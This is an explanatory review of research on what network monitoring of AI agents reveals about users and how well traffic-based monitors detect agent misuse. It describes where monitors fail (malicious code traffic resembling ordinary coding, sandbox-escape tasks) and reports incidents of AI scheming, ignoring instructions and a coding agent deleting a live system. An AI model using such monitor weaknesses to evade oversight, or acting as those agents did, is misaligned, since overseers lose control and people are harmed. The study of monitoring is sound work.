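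The researchers also tested how the agent's reports changed when it had fewer sites to draw on. A language model rated the reports 8.55 out of 10 with all the sites, 8.54 with 10% of them (about seven per task), and 7.65 with 2%. By this measure, most of the agent's browsing added very little to the reports. But only drastic cuts in the number of sites protected the user. With 20% left, the observer still scored 0.725 for function and 0.475 for meaning.

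Judging by the same figures, ECH would make little difference on average while only a minority of sites use it. When Jeong and colleagues removed 20% of the sites, the score for meaning fell only from 0.520 to 0.515. ECH could matter more to the man if the names it hid included those of the multiple sclerosis charity and the clinic.

### Inferring facts about the user

A second set of tests looked at what an observer could learn about someone over a week. It used 35 invented personas whose profiles listed 32 traits, including age, religion, income and political views. The researchers chose five traits at random for each persona. GPT-4o then wrote three to five requests for each of seven browsing sessions, with instructions to reveal each chosen trait in at least one request. AutoGen carried out the requests, and another language model guessed as many of the 32 traits as it could from the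 sites visited.

After three sessions, most personas had six to ten traits with a score above 0.7. After seven sessions, most had 12 to 14, and some had as many as 19. Regular use therefore reveals more than a single task, if the observer can tell that the sessions belong to the same user. An internet provider can usually link sessions to at least a household, because it knows which customer has each connection.

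An observer could score above 0.7 with a wrong guess, because the scoring gave partial credit for numbers that were close. An income guess that was off by $50,000 a year scored 0.75, and an age guess that was off by eight years scored about 0.73. An advertiser might find such guesses useful, but they are too rough to identify anybody.

The highest scores were for some of the easiest traits to guess. The observer scored 0.98 for health insurance, 0.90 for veteran status, 0.88 for employment status and 0.86 for the language spoken at home. The profiles follow American categories, and most American adults have health insurance, have never served in the armed forces and speak English at home. An observer who gave those answers for everyone, without looking at any traffic, would usually be right. The study that used electricity readings to work out whether anyone was home had the same problem.

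Scores were between 0.73 and 0.77 for marital status, sex, race and religion, and between 0.66 and 0.70 for political views, citizenship, education and income. Jeong and colleagues describe the second group as well above random guessing, but it would be fairer to compare the scores with those from always giving the most common answer. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of each score came from the traffic.

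The traits that GPT-4o had deliberately written into the requests typically scored above 0.7. This is unsurprising, since a Catholic's request about church volunteering is likely to lead to Catholic websites. The other traits are a more important test of whether traffic reveals things the user never mentioned. They usually scored lower, though often above 0.5. Only five traits were chosen for each persona, so a persona with 19 high scores must have had at least 14 for traits that weren't chosen. Some of those were probably easy to guess. GPT-4o may have unintentionally included others in the requests, because it had the persona's whole profile when it wrote them.

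The paper is inconsistent about which kinds of trait are easiest to infer. Its text gives a median score of 0.90 for demographic traits, such as age and religion, and 0.53 for occupational ones, such as industry and job. But a table gives medians of about 0.44 for demographic traits and 0.90 for occupational ones, so neither set of medians can support a conclusion. The averages are more consistent, at about 0.45 for demographic traits and 0.7 for occupational ones, which suggests that people's work was easier to infer than their background.

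### What the tested protections achieved

The main protection Jeong and colleagues tested was running decoy requests alongside the real one. With one decoy, the observer's score for function fell from 0.770 to 0.610 and its score for meaning from 0.520 to 0.420. With five, the scores fell to 0.565 and 0.395. The abstract's figure of a 29% average reduction matches the five-decoy result averaged over all six of the paper's measures. Putting all the sites in random order weakened the protection, raising the five-decoy function score from 0.565 to 0.650. The reported reductions for traits are hard to interpret because they use the disputed medians. Decoys also take more time and use more data, since the agent has to carry out several tasks to answer one request.

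### A test on newer agents

The closest thing to a replication so far is *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, November 2026). It applied the same method to four newer agents, each running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as a comparison for its own method.

On 500 questions from the Stack Exchange websites, the method identified the broad topic group with an F1 of 0.73, which measures something different from the earlier 73%. Liang and colleagues used only eight groups, such as health, finance and technology, so a method could score perfectly without learning which disease or investment a question was about. Still, the result supports the finding that lists of sites reveal a task's general topic, and shows that this also applies to newer agents. These agents left about 40 entries per task, even after the researchers had removed adverts and trackers.

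In contrast, the method's F1 for groups of traits was only 0.08 on conversations with 26 personas. One likely reason is that each conversation was about a single subject, such as finding a university, whereas GPT-4o had written the earlier requests specifically to reveal traits. The scoring also differed, since F1 for whole groups gives no credit for an income guess that is off by $50,000.

Liang and colleagues warn that older methods may have become less effective when adapted to their test, and they had an interest in showing that their own method was better. The two trait results are therefore not directly comparable. But a drop this large is a good reason to doubt that a week of ordinary requests would reveal a dozen traits of a real person.

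### How far the results apply to real users

The tests on requests are small. If individual scores typically differed from the average by about 0.25, an average over 20 requests would have a margin of error of about 0.11. That is larger than most of the differences between the main setting, the FedWeb requests and the open models. The drops in function and meaning with AutoGen and Browser-Use are larger than this margin, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

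OpenAI models ran the agent in the main setting, guessed the requests and graded the guesses. The scores could be too high for two reasons. The grader was instructed to be generous with partial matches, and the guessing model may have been trained on some of the requests, because the request collections had been public for around a decade.

The trait tests used invented users. This protected real people's privacy, but a language model writing as a persona may express the persona's traits more clearly and more often than a real user would. *PersonaFingerprint* (Song, Wang and Martin, 2026), which inferred browsing styles from traffic shape alone, also used invented users, so its results have the same weakness. Real people also use agents for work, for relatives and out of curiosity, which would mislead an observer who assumed that every request was about the user.

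Jeong and colleagues' choice of agents probably made the leak look larger than it would be for some users. They left out larger open models partly because these often answered from memory without searching the web. They also instructed AutoGen and Browser-Use to visit at least five pages per task. An agent that answers from memory may contact no sites, leaving the observer with nothing to analyse. Newer models can answer more from memory, so they may need to browse less for simple questions, but people also give them longer tasks that require more browsing. An agent would probably still search the web to answer the man's question, because treatments and trials change.

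All the tests assume the observer can read the site names. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge encrypted look-ups and ECH could reduce what an observer sees, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) points out that the study also assumes the user has no VPN. Jeong's group recommends VPNs and anonymity networks as the only robust protection, yet lists VPN companies among the possible observers. Tor does not have that weakness, though many websites block visitors who use it.

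## What do the size and timing of an agent's encrypted traffic reveal?

When an agent runs in a provider's data centre, the user's internet provider may see only one site name, such as chatgpt.com. It can learn more only from the size and timing of the data. Researchers first studied ordinary chatbots, and by 2024 they could recover parts of some conversations this way. Agents leave a more detailed pattern than chatbots, but so far it has mainly revealed which agent someone is using and what kind of work it is doing. That may not reveal much about what the person wants from the agent.

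### Why a streamed answer leaves a pattern

A language model writes its answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Most chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading. Encryption hides the token but adds only a fixed amount to its length. If each message carries one token, an observer can work out how many characters each token has.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed how much word lengths could reveal about a chatbot's answer. If the answer contained the phrase "an itchy rash", the observer would see words of two, five and four letters. Many phrases fit those lengths. Weiss and colleagues calculated that a sentence missing two nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. They narrowed the possibilities with a language model that had learned the chatbot's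 usual phrasing and used each guessed sentence as context for the next.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper about finding unapproved agents on office computers, gives the published results for Weiss and colleagues' method, which reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. The preprint by Weiss and colleagues had 29% and 55%. They found the leak in services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several others, but not in Google's Bard.

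These figures are for the services as they were in early 2024. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, responded by adding text of random length to each token. Other providers send several tokens together or pad messages to standard sizes. Zhang and colleagues judged in 2025 that such measures largely defeated existing methods for reconstructing conversations.

### Looking for one topic among all others

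*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could tell if a conversation was about one topic chosen in advance, which is easier than reading the answer. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering. They put 100 versions of that question to 28 models, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained a classifier on 80 of the versions and tested whether it could recognise the other 20.

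The classifiers did very well on many models. McDonald and Bar Or projected the classifiers' precision for traffic in which only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. The table groups the models by how precision changed as the observer tried to find a larger share of those conversations.

| Models | Precision when finding 5% | Precision when finding 20% | Precision when finding 50% |
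|---|---|---|---|
| 8, including GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9, including o1-mini and DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.2–10.5% |
| 3, including Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.3–0.4% |
| 8, including Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.1–2.3% | 0.1–0.8% | 0.2% or less |

A precision of 100% here means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, which was too small to show how rare false alarms would be among millions of conversations. Four models have a precision of 10.5%, which is what the precision formula gives for one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the collection. A single mistake was therefore enough to lower precision from 100% to 10.5%. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 questions could have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.026%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, precision would be about 16% when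 the observer found half the target conversations.

Microsoft warns that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data. Still, a precision of 10% would make a flagged conversation 1,000 times more likely than an average one to be about the chosen topic. An official looking for dissidents might consider that enough reason to investigate.

The choice of questions probably helped the classifiers too. Many of the 100 versions were ways of asking whether money laundering is illegal, so the answers would have been similar. The Quora questions ranged from rainbows to job interviews, and few were probably about whether other financial crimes are illegal. Multiple sclerosis would probably be harder to detect, because people with the disease ask about drugs, fatigue, work and pregnancy. A classifier would have to recognise all of these as one topic while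 rejecting similar questions about other diseases.

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025 and collected all their main results before any provider made a fix. OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text to each streamed message.

In a test on GPT-4o mini running on Microsoft's service, this padding lowered the classifier's average precision only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft says the attack is no longer a practical risk. Both can be true because a small drop in average precision can matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main test, a model with an average precision of 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% when the observer tried to find one in ten of the target conversations. But the fix may not last, because padding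 does not hide timing and McDonald and Bar Or found that classifiers improved with more training data.

### Why agents leave more pattern than chat

A chatbot's text answer usually produces a fairly even flow of small messages. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents differ because they handle images, code and files as well as text, and because they work in steps, each with its own delay.

Two of their recordings show the difference. A diagram-drawing agent wrote a description of the layout, made one call to an outside service, waited a long time, and then set off several further requests from the user's browser. An agent that searches scientific literature made a quick call at the start, then sent a long stream of text as it summarised what it had found. Padding each word does not hide a long wait or a large image download.

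An observer can learn something from these steps even without knowing how much data passed. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) removed all measures of data size from traffic recordings of agents working in teams. A classifier still identified the right kind of task out of ten in 54% to 59% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing.

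### Recognising activities and agents

Zhang and colleagues built a system called AgentPrint and tested it on GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people customise with their own instructions, files and tools. All GPTs run on ChatGPT's website, so an observer cannot tell them apart by site name. The team chose 50 of the most popular, wrote 150 prompts for each, and recorded the traffic as an automated browser submitted them. They kept 7,311 recordings after discarding unsuitable ones.

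AgentPrint first had to recognise which of five things an agent was doing:

- calling an outside service
- analysing a document
- generating an image
- sending the user to another website
- answering in plain text

The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The imaginary detector in the first section, with 90% recall and 8% precision, would have an F1 of about 0.15. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare activity counts as much as a common one.

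The classifier's macro F1 for the five activities was 0.924 according to the main text and 0.889 according to the appendix, both of which are high. It most often confused plain text with redirecting the user, and it mistook some redirections for calls to an outside service.

The macro F1 for recognising the 50 agents was 0.866 in the closed world. This included traffic between the user's browser and other companies' sites, which some agents trigger in distinctive ways. The score fell to 0.824 with only the traffic to ChatGPT. Agents with unusual tools were easiest to recognise, while general-purpose agents that mostly answered in text were often confused with one another.

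In the open-world test, where the user might be using an agent outside the 50, the score was 0.848, or 0.812 with only the traffic to ChatGPT. This small drop is weak evidence that an observer would do as well in practice, because only 428 recordings, about 6% of the total, were of other agents. In 2024 there were more than 750,000 GPTs. The 50 popular ones had about 48 million conversations by late August, while all GPTs together had more than 172 million by October. Roughly seven in ten conversations were therefore with agents outside the 50, and the observer would also have to exclude everyone using ordinary ChatGPT.

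Some of Zhang and colleagues' choices made the task easier, and others made it harder. They left out GPTs that used no special tools, wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function, and discarded short text-only answers. A real user might ask a diagram agent to write an email, which would leave no trace of a diagram. The team also assumed that the observer knew when each session began and that the user did nothing else online. They made the task harder by giving identical prompts to agents with similar functions and by preferring single requests to long conversations, which would have revealed more.

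### From agents to occupations

Someone who often uses a legal research agent is more likely than most people to be a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a record of the agents someone uses could reveal their occupation. They sorted the 923 occupations in O*NET, a US government database, into 12 broad categories, such as managers, medical workers and teachers. (The tables of results list only 11.) The method could name three categories for each person, and its answer counted as correct if one of them was right.

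It succeeded for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in the 551 occupations that language models could help with most. Across all 923 occupations, it succeeded for 58.9% of 5,538 simulated users. Three random guesses from 12 categories would include the right one 25% of the time.

As with the invented personas in the previous section, a fairer comparison is with an observer who always gives the most common answers. The table shows how often that observer would be right here.

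| Group | Method's first guess | Always the most common category | Method's three guesses | Always the three most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users | 41% | 21% | 74% | 52% |
| 49 real participants | 46% | 27% | 69% | 67% |

For the real participants, the widely quoted figure of 69.1% is barely better than naming managers, technologists and clerical workers every time. The method's first guess was right far more often than always guessing "manager" would have been, but with 49 people, that advantage amounts to about ten correct answers. The first guess was right 90% of the time for medical workers, but there were only six of them.

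The 49 participants, recruited through an online survey platform, looked through a list of 55 agents, picked those they would probably use at work, and ranked their top five. Zhang and colleagues captured no traffic from these people; they added random errors to the lists to imitate AgentPrint's mistakes. The result therefore shows that people's choice of tools gives some information about their work, which is plausible, but it does not show that an observer has inferred a real person's occupation from encrypted traffic.

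The simulated users are even weaker evidence. For each occupation, one language model generated a description of a working day, and another chose the five agents that would help most. The inference method relied on a third model's judgements of which work activities each agent could help with. The score may be high partly because language models match tools to jobs in similar ways. Real people also choose agents for other reasons, such as price, habit or a colleague's recommendation.

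### Models, prompts and team tasks

Canale and Soulis also cite the September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues for its success in identifying which model produced an answer. Its balanced accuracy on this task was 97.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each category, so a classifier cannot score well just by favouring the most common one. The benchmark also tested whether traffic reveals the kind of prompt a user has sent or the kind of task a team of agents is working on.

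| What the observer had to identify | Options | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answer | 10 | 97.7% | 10% |
| Kind of prompt, from the answer's traffic alone | 6 | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Kind of team task, from all recorded traffic | 10 | 85–86% | 10% |
| Kind of team task, from one agent's traffic | 10 | 66.5–78% | 10% |
| Kind of team task, after training on teams organised differently | 10 | 52% | 10% |

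The abstract gives higher figures for two of these tests (76.7% for kinds of prompt and 90.7% for team tasks), but the detailed results do not support them.

The score for identifying the model is the highest but probably matters least for privacy. Many people use the same model, so knowing which one wrote an answer reveals little about the person using it. The score also came from ten small open models on the researchers' own server, without the delays and changing load of a busy commercial service. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers reworded the prompts.

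The kinds of prompt included requests to summarise text, write code and solve mathematical problems. Pouryousef and colleagues tested the classifier on prompts that were not in its training data, which makes the result more convincing, but there were only ten prompts of each kind. The length of a prompt also helped reveal its kind, because a request to summarise a text usually contains the text, so they focused on the traffic of the answers. Code and mathematics were the hardest to tell apart, probably because both produce long answers in several steps.

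In the team tasks, two to five agents, all using the same small model, worked together on jobs such as fixing software, reviewing contracts or answering medical exam questions. The observer saw each agent's traffic with the model but not the messages between agents, and already knew where each task began and ended. Changing how the agents shared their work lowered accuracy from 83% to 52% (last row of the table). This result is the most important one for anyone who wants to use such a method widely, because real teams of agents vary in many other ways too.

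### Which agent, which activity or which goal

A claim that encrypted traffic "reveals what an agent is doing" could mean that it reveals which agent is running, what kind of activity the agent is carrying out, or what its user wants. If the man with multiple sclerosis asks a cloud-run agent to compare treatments, the third meaning would be that the traffic reveals he wants to compare them.

If an observer identifies the agent, the harm depends on how specialised it is. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to estimate, from the names and descriptions of 12,432 GPTs, what someone could infer about a person just from knowing that they used each one. The model estimated that 110 would point to a specific fact about the user's health and another 346 would give a vaguer hint, together less than 4% of the total. About 80% would indicate something about the user's occupation. These estimates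 weren't tested on users, but they fit the earlier comparison between specialised agents and smart-home devices.

Identifying the agent's activity would reveal less about him. AgentPrint might show that his agent had called an outside service or analysed a document, but an agent planning someone's holiday might do the same. The benchmark's category of medical questions is closer to his secret, but it covers every disease. Tests on ANT, another dataset of agent traffic, also identify types of task but not the reasons for them.

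Neither AgentPrint nor the benchmark tested whether an observer could recover a goal as specific as his. Whisper Leak came closer, but it tested a chatbot, and the observer had picked the topic to look for beforehand. When an observer can see site names, they reveal the subject of an agent's task much more directly than the size and timing of its traffic do.

The fixes that followed Weiss and colleagues' work may not have fully solved the problem. Pouryousef and colleagues cite NetEcho, a 2025 method that reconstructs both prompts and answers from the traffic of chat services. Canale and Soulis point out that traffic analysis currently needs a separately trained model for each agent and provider, and that its results are only probable. They also object in principle to employers using it to find unapproved agents, because a method that infers topics "comes uncomfortably close to the content"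 that such a tool should not examine.

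## How well does the same monitoring detect misuse?

Monitoring agent traffic exposes information about users, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many harmful agents it would catch and how many innocent users it would flag. In the most complete test so far, attacks on a website were easy to detect from traffic, but many detection methods missed agents writing malicious code. In ordinary use, most alerts would probably be false alarms.

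### A dataset for auditing agents

*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) is a dataset for testing whether organisations can audit agents without reading private content. The researchers recorded 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks, using five combinations of software and model, such as Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also kept each agent's own log, so they know what the agent was doing at each point in the traffic.

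| Scenario | Example of a task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Work on code and data | Fixing a bug in a real software project | 516 |
| General questions | Finding facts on several web pages and combining them | 1,014 |
| Scientific evidence | Answering a medical question from published papers | 853 |
| Operating applications | Shopping or posting on a forum through a browser | 315 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Attacking a website | 416 |

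The misuse scenario has three tasks. In one, the agent writes code for known attack techniques. In another, it tries to break out of a restricted environment for running code. In the third, it attacks Juice Shop, a web shop deliberately full of security holes for training.

Li and colleagues tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on these recordings. Eight, including Deep Fingerprinting, are website-fingerprinting methods that examine the traffic of a whole run. The other five classify each connection separately and then combine the results. The team hid all network addresses so that no method could succeed just by recognising a server. The test is therefore a fairly mild form of monitoring, because a real overseer would usually see addresses and site names too. That information might improve detection but would reveal much more about users.

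### Why every method looks accurate

All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at telling malicious runs from innocent ones, yet seven detected fewer than half of the malicious runs. This can happen because 189 of the 209 test runs were innocent, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been 90.4% accurate.

The table converts the published rates for seven of the methods into numbers of runs.

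| Method | Malicious runs caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 189 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raising an alarm | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| YaTC and NetMamba | 5 | 0 | 92.8% |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

AWF caught three cases of misuse but also raised three false alarms, so it was exactly as accurate as never raising an alarm. Deep Fingerprinting did well, making five mistakes in 209 runs, one more than Tik-Tok, the most accurate method.

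### Website attacks stand out, malicious code does not

YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected nearly all the attacks on the web shop and none of the other malicious runs. An agent attacking a website scans it and tries one hostile input after another, which produces unusual traffic. An agent writing malicious code mostly consults its model, writes a file and runs it, as any coding agent does. The malicious part is the text of the code, which encryption hides.

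Some differences remain, such as repeated attempts to get past a restriction and extra calls to the model. They are spread over the whole run, which may be why methods that examine whole runs generally did better. Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM did fairly well on all three misuse tasks, so even malicious coding leaves some trace in the traffic.

Monitoring users may add the least for the misuse that is easiest to detect. A website under attack receives the hostile requests, so its owner can look for them without anyone monitoring the attacker's connection.

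These results may also overstate how well the methods work, because the training and test runs came from the same 20 tasks. A method could have learned to recognise the Juice Shop exercise, for example, without learning what attacks have in common. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured this effect in records of agents' tool calls. The score was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that did not read content scored 0.898 when training and test sessions shared tasks, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. The drop for network traffic could be larger or smaller, but an overseer would meet kinds of misuse that were not in the training data.

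ANT's innocent tasks do not include legitimate security work. Testing a website with its owner's permission would produce much the same traffic as the attack on Juice Shop. All the misuse in the dataset is hacking. An agent helping with fraud or gathering information on dangerous pathogens would probably look like any other agent that writes messages or reads papers.

### From test scores to false alarms

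Nobody knows how often people give agents malicious tasks, but the rate is almost certainly far below the one run in ten in this test. Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.011. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, then among 100,000 runs it would catch 85 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,099 of the 99,900 innocent ones. About 7% of its alerts would be right, compared with 17 of 19 in the test.

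The test is too small to estimate these rates precisely. At 95% confidence, catching 17 of 20 malicious runs is consistent with a true recall of 62% to 97%, and two false alarms in 189 innocent runs are consistent with a false-positive rate of 0.1% to 3.8%. The uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone would put the share of correct alerts between about 2% and 40%. Even the five methods that raised no false alarms could have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.6%.

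Because people use agents repeatedly, even a false alarm rate of 1.1% per task adds up. If errors were independent, someone who ran 100 innocent tasks would have about a two in three chance of triggering at least one alert. In practice, the errors would probably cluster, so most people would never be flagged, while security testers and others whose ordinary work resembles an attack would be flagged repeatedly.

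### Could the traffic itself clear an innocent user?

An overseer with 1,184 alerts might try to dismiss most of them by inferring what each agent was doing from the same traffic. Li and colleagues tested this at two levels of detail.

The methods first had to classify each run into one of five scenarios. Their accuracy ranged from 0.431 to 0.727, compared with 0.344 for always guessing "general questions", the most common scenario. They most often confused scientific evidence with general questions, since in both the agent searches, reads and writes an answer. Across all 13 methods, 35.1% of the runs on scientific evidence were misclassified as general questions, and 22.8% of the general questions as scientific evidence. This confusion would benefit the man with multiple sclerosis, because with addresses hidden, his comparison of treatments would look much like any other search.

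The traffic between the agent and its model carried much of the information about the scenario. When Li and colleagues retrained the eight website-fingerprinting methods on that traffic alone, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. An observer who sees only the connection to the AI provider may therefore learn as much about the general kind of work as one who sees all the agent's traffic, at least when addresses are hidden.

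Individual steps were harder to recognise. A language model had labelled each step from the agent's log, and the team sorted the labels into 47 groups, such as searching, creating code and SQL injection (an attack that slips commands to a website's database). The eight website-fingerprinting methods put between 35.5% and 46.2% of steps in the right group, compared with 25% for always answering "search". The ten most common groups made up 72% of the steps but more than 91% of each method's correct answers, so the methods usually missed rare steps. They also mixed up related steps. For example, 37 of the 204 steps in which an agent fetched a page were mistaken for searches.

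Some of these errors may come from the labels, because the 47 groups overlapped and repeating the sorting from a different starting point gave only moderately similar groups. Agents also do the same task in different ways. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in the mix of steps, compared with 35% for differences between scenarios.

Because the monitoring recognizes an agent's steps so poorly, an overseer could rarely clear someone of suspicion from the traffic alone. Somebody would have to look at the agent's logs, question the user or ask the AI company for the original request. A false alarm about the man with multiple sclerosis could end with a stranger reading about his illness, even though the traffic that set it off revealed nothing about it. In an office, the investigator might have to find the right person first. Canale and Soulis point out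 that traffic analysis does not identify the program or user behind a connection, which software on the device can do.

### More revealing records

Overseers could monitor something more informative than encrypted traffic, such as records of which tools an agent calls and what it sends them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that use these records. The detectors were meant to find agents that an attacker had hijacked, so the user was usually a victim, but the problem of false alarms is the same.

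Abbasi and colleagues first reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both kinds of session, between 16% and 86% were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations checked what would happen if attacks were rarer. They then checked this for their own detectors, one of which used tool names and general behaviour and had an AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions under attack, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which only 7.6% would be correct. That is about 12 false alarms for each true one, close to the figure for Deep Fingerprinting even though attacks were 20 times more common.

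Precision also depended on which innocent sessions were in the test. It was 11.7% when they were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks. This makes ANT's lack of legitimate security work more serious, because its innocent runs may be easier to recognize as harmless than those on a real network.

None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of sessions did better than chance on another. The only detector that worked on both was a language model trained on neither. It compares the agent's actions with the user's request to check whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user did not set. Its AUROC on recorded agent runs was 0.93, but at a 2% attack rate, fewer than 10% of its alerts would be correct with an open model. With a commercial model, 32% would be correct on the same runs but only 5% on the other collection. This method requires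 reading the user's request, which may state the private goal outright.

Zavrak found the same trade-off. On new tasks, reading what agents sent to their tools and what the tools returned raised the score from 0.640 to between 0.89 and 0.975, depending on the method. Zavrak notes that the weaker detector may be the only option where privacy rules forbid reading content. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) also says that monitors can identify some attacks only by combining decrypted content with network behaviour.

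### Monitoring as a first filter

Investigators don't have to act on an alert alone. In the example above, a flagged run is about 72 times more likely than an average run to be malicious. If investigators checked each alert against separate, equally reliable evidence, they would keep 72 of the 85 true alerts and only about 12 of the 1,099 false ones, so about 86% of the remaining cases would be malicious. They would closely examine only about 1% of all runs, which is far less intrusive than reading everyone's logs.

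That calculation works only if the second kind of evidence is wrong in different cases from the first. A complaint from the victim of an attack would meet that condition, but a second traffic-analysis method probably wouldn't, because the same unusual but innocent traffic could cause false alarms in both. The filter also doesn't help with the malicious runs it misses, and several methods missed every run involving malicious code.

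*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers what outside evidence might be available. It focuses on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, rather than on people misusing agents. One of the 14 experts interviewed called monitoring traffic to the companies that run AI models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". A few companies run nearly all the most capable models, and an agent that depends on one of these models has to keep contacting the company that runs it.

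Bollinger and colleagues say the amount of traffic to AI companies is a weak sign of misuse, because ordinary developers now produce so much of it. Only unusual scale or timing stands out. Such traffic would presumably be more suspicious from a server that has no reason to run an agent than from a programmer's laptop.

Other interviewees were more doubtful. A security engineer said that after years of trying to flag unusual behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that", and that human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. Another interviewee thought it more practical to look at what agents produce than to search their technical traces.

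Some of the most useful evidence so far came from conversations that users had shared publicly, rather than from network traffic or private logs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems shared between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or ignoring instructions. The search exposed nothing that users had not already published, but it does not show how common such behaviour is, because people tend to share striking conversations.

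Bollinger and colleagues regard public sources as a complement to other evidence because they cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Network monitoring can also miss serious damage that an agent does using access it legitimately has. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that deleted and rebuilt a live system during a routine task, causing a 13-hour outage without setting off the usual security alarms.

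Traffic records may be most useful when an organisation already knows what its agents' traffic should look like. In *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026), a coordinating agent sent five others to explore a simulated map while the system counted successful and failed messages between each pair. In the simplest arrangement, the five were supposed to message only the coordinator, so a message between any two of them would stand out. This check doesn't require knowing how the agents work internally. Tsoukatos and colleagues report no detection rates, and the method depends on knowing in advance who should contact whom. A company can specify that for a team of agents with fixed roles, but not for a personal research agent.

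## How much would network-level monitoring of agents expose, on present evidence?

An observer who can read the names of the sites a personal research agent visits will usually learn what kind of task it is doing and roughly what the subject is. The exact goal is harder to infer, and lasting facts about the user are harder still. If the agent runs in a provider's data centre, an outside observer learns much less, perhaps only which agent is running and the broad kind of work. These are estimates from laboratory tests, since none of the agent studies described so far tried its method on the live traffic of people doing their own work.

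### An estimate for each level of recording

Records that contain only an identifier have had the least testing. The closest thing to a test on real requests is *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026). Many companies use a router, a program that sends some requests to a cheap AI model and others to an expensive one. Its log can show who asked and which model answered without containing any of the text. Chen ran real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations through several routers. One router sent medical requests to the expensive model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length.

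Chen could use 20 of that router's choices to separate people who often asked medical questions from people who never did, with an AUROC of 0.71 (0.5 is guessing). The signal was faint and below the 0.75 target Chen had set in advance, and the language models that labelled requests as medical had failed Chen's own accuracy check. But the signal came from a log that most people would consider harmless, with only one cheap-or-expensive choice per request.

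The table combines this result with those from earlier sections.

| What the record contains | Agent used | Type of task | Specific goal | Lasting personal traits | Strength of evidence | Main studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | Yes, by design | Only if the agent is specialised | Rarely | Perhaps a line of work or a frequent interest, after many uses | Weak: simulated users, and small or exploratory tests with real ones | Zhang and colleagues; Chen |
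| Traffic shape | Often, if it is one of a known set | Often, in broad categories | Unlikely, unless the observer is looking for one chosen topic | Little, except through the choice of agents | Moderate in the laboratory, untested in the field | Zhang and colleagues; Pouryousef and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Site names | Often the company whose model it calls, less often the agent itself | Usually | Sometimes; the general subject more often | Uncertain, because two tests disagree | Moderate for tasks, weak for traits | Jeong and colleagues; Liang and colleagues |
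| Full addresses or content | Usually, from content | Nearly always | Often from addresses, almost always from content | Probably many, over time | One small test for addresses; content needs little inference | Jeong and colleagues |

These entries are judgements, not measured rates. They assume the observer knows which traffic comes from the agent and where each task begins and ends, as the observers in most of these tests did. They also apply to one person's traffic. In a search through everyone's traffic for something rare, most flags could still be wrong.

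For the man with multiple sclerosis, exposure increases most when monitoring captures site names as well as the shape of traffic. The identifier of a general-purpose agent would reveal nothing about his illness, and the shape of its traffic would suggest only that he had looked something up. The names of a patients' charity and a trials register would probably reveal the disease. Full addresses might reveal which drug he was considering.

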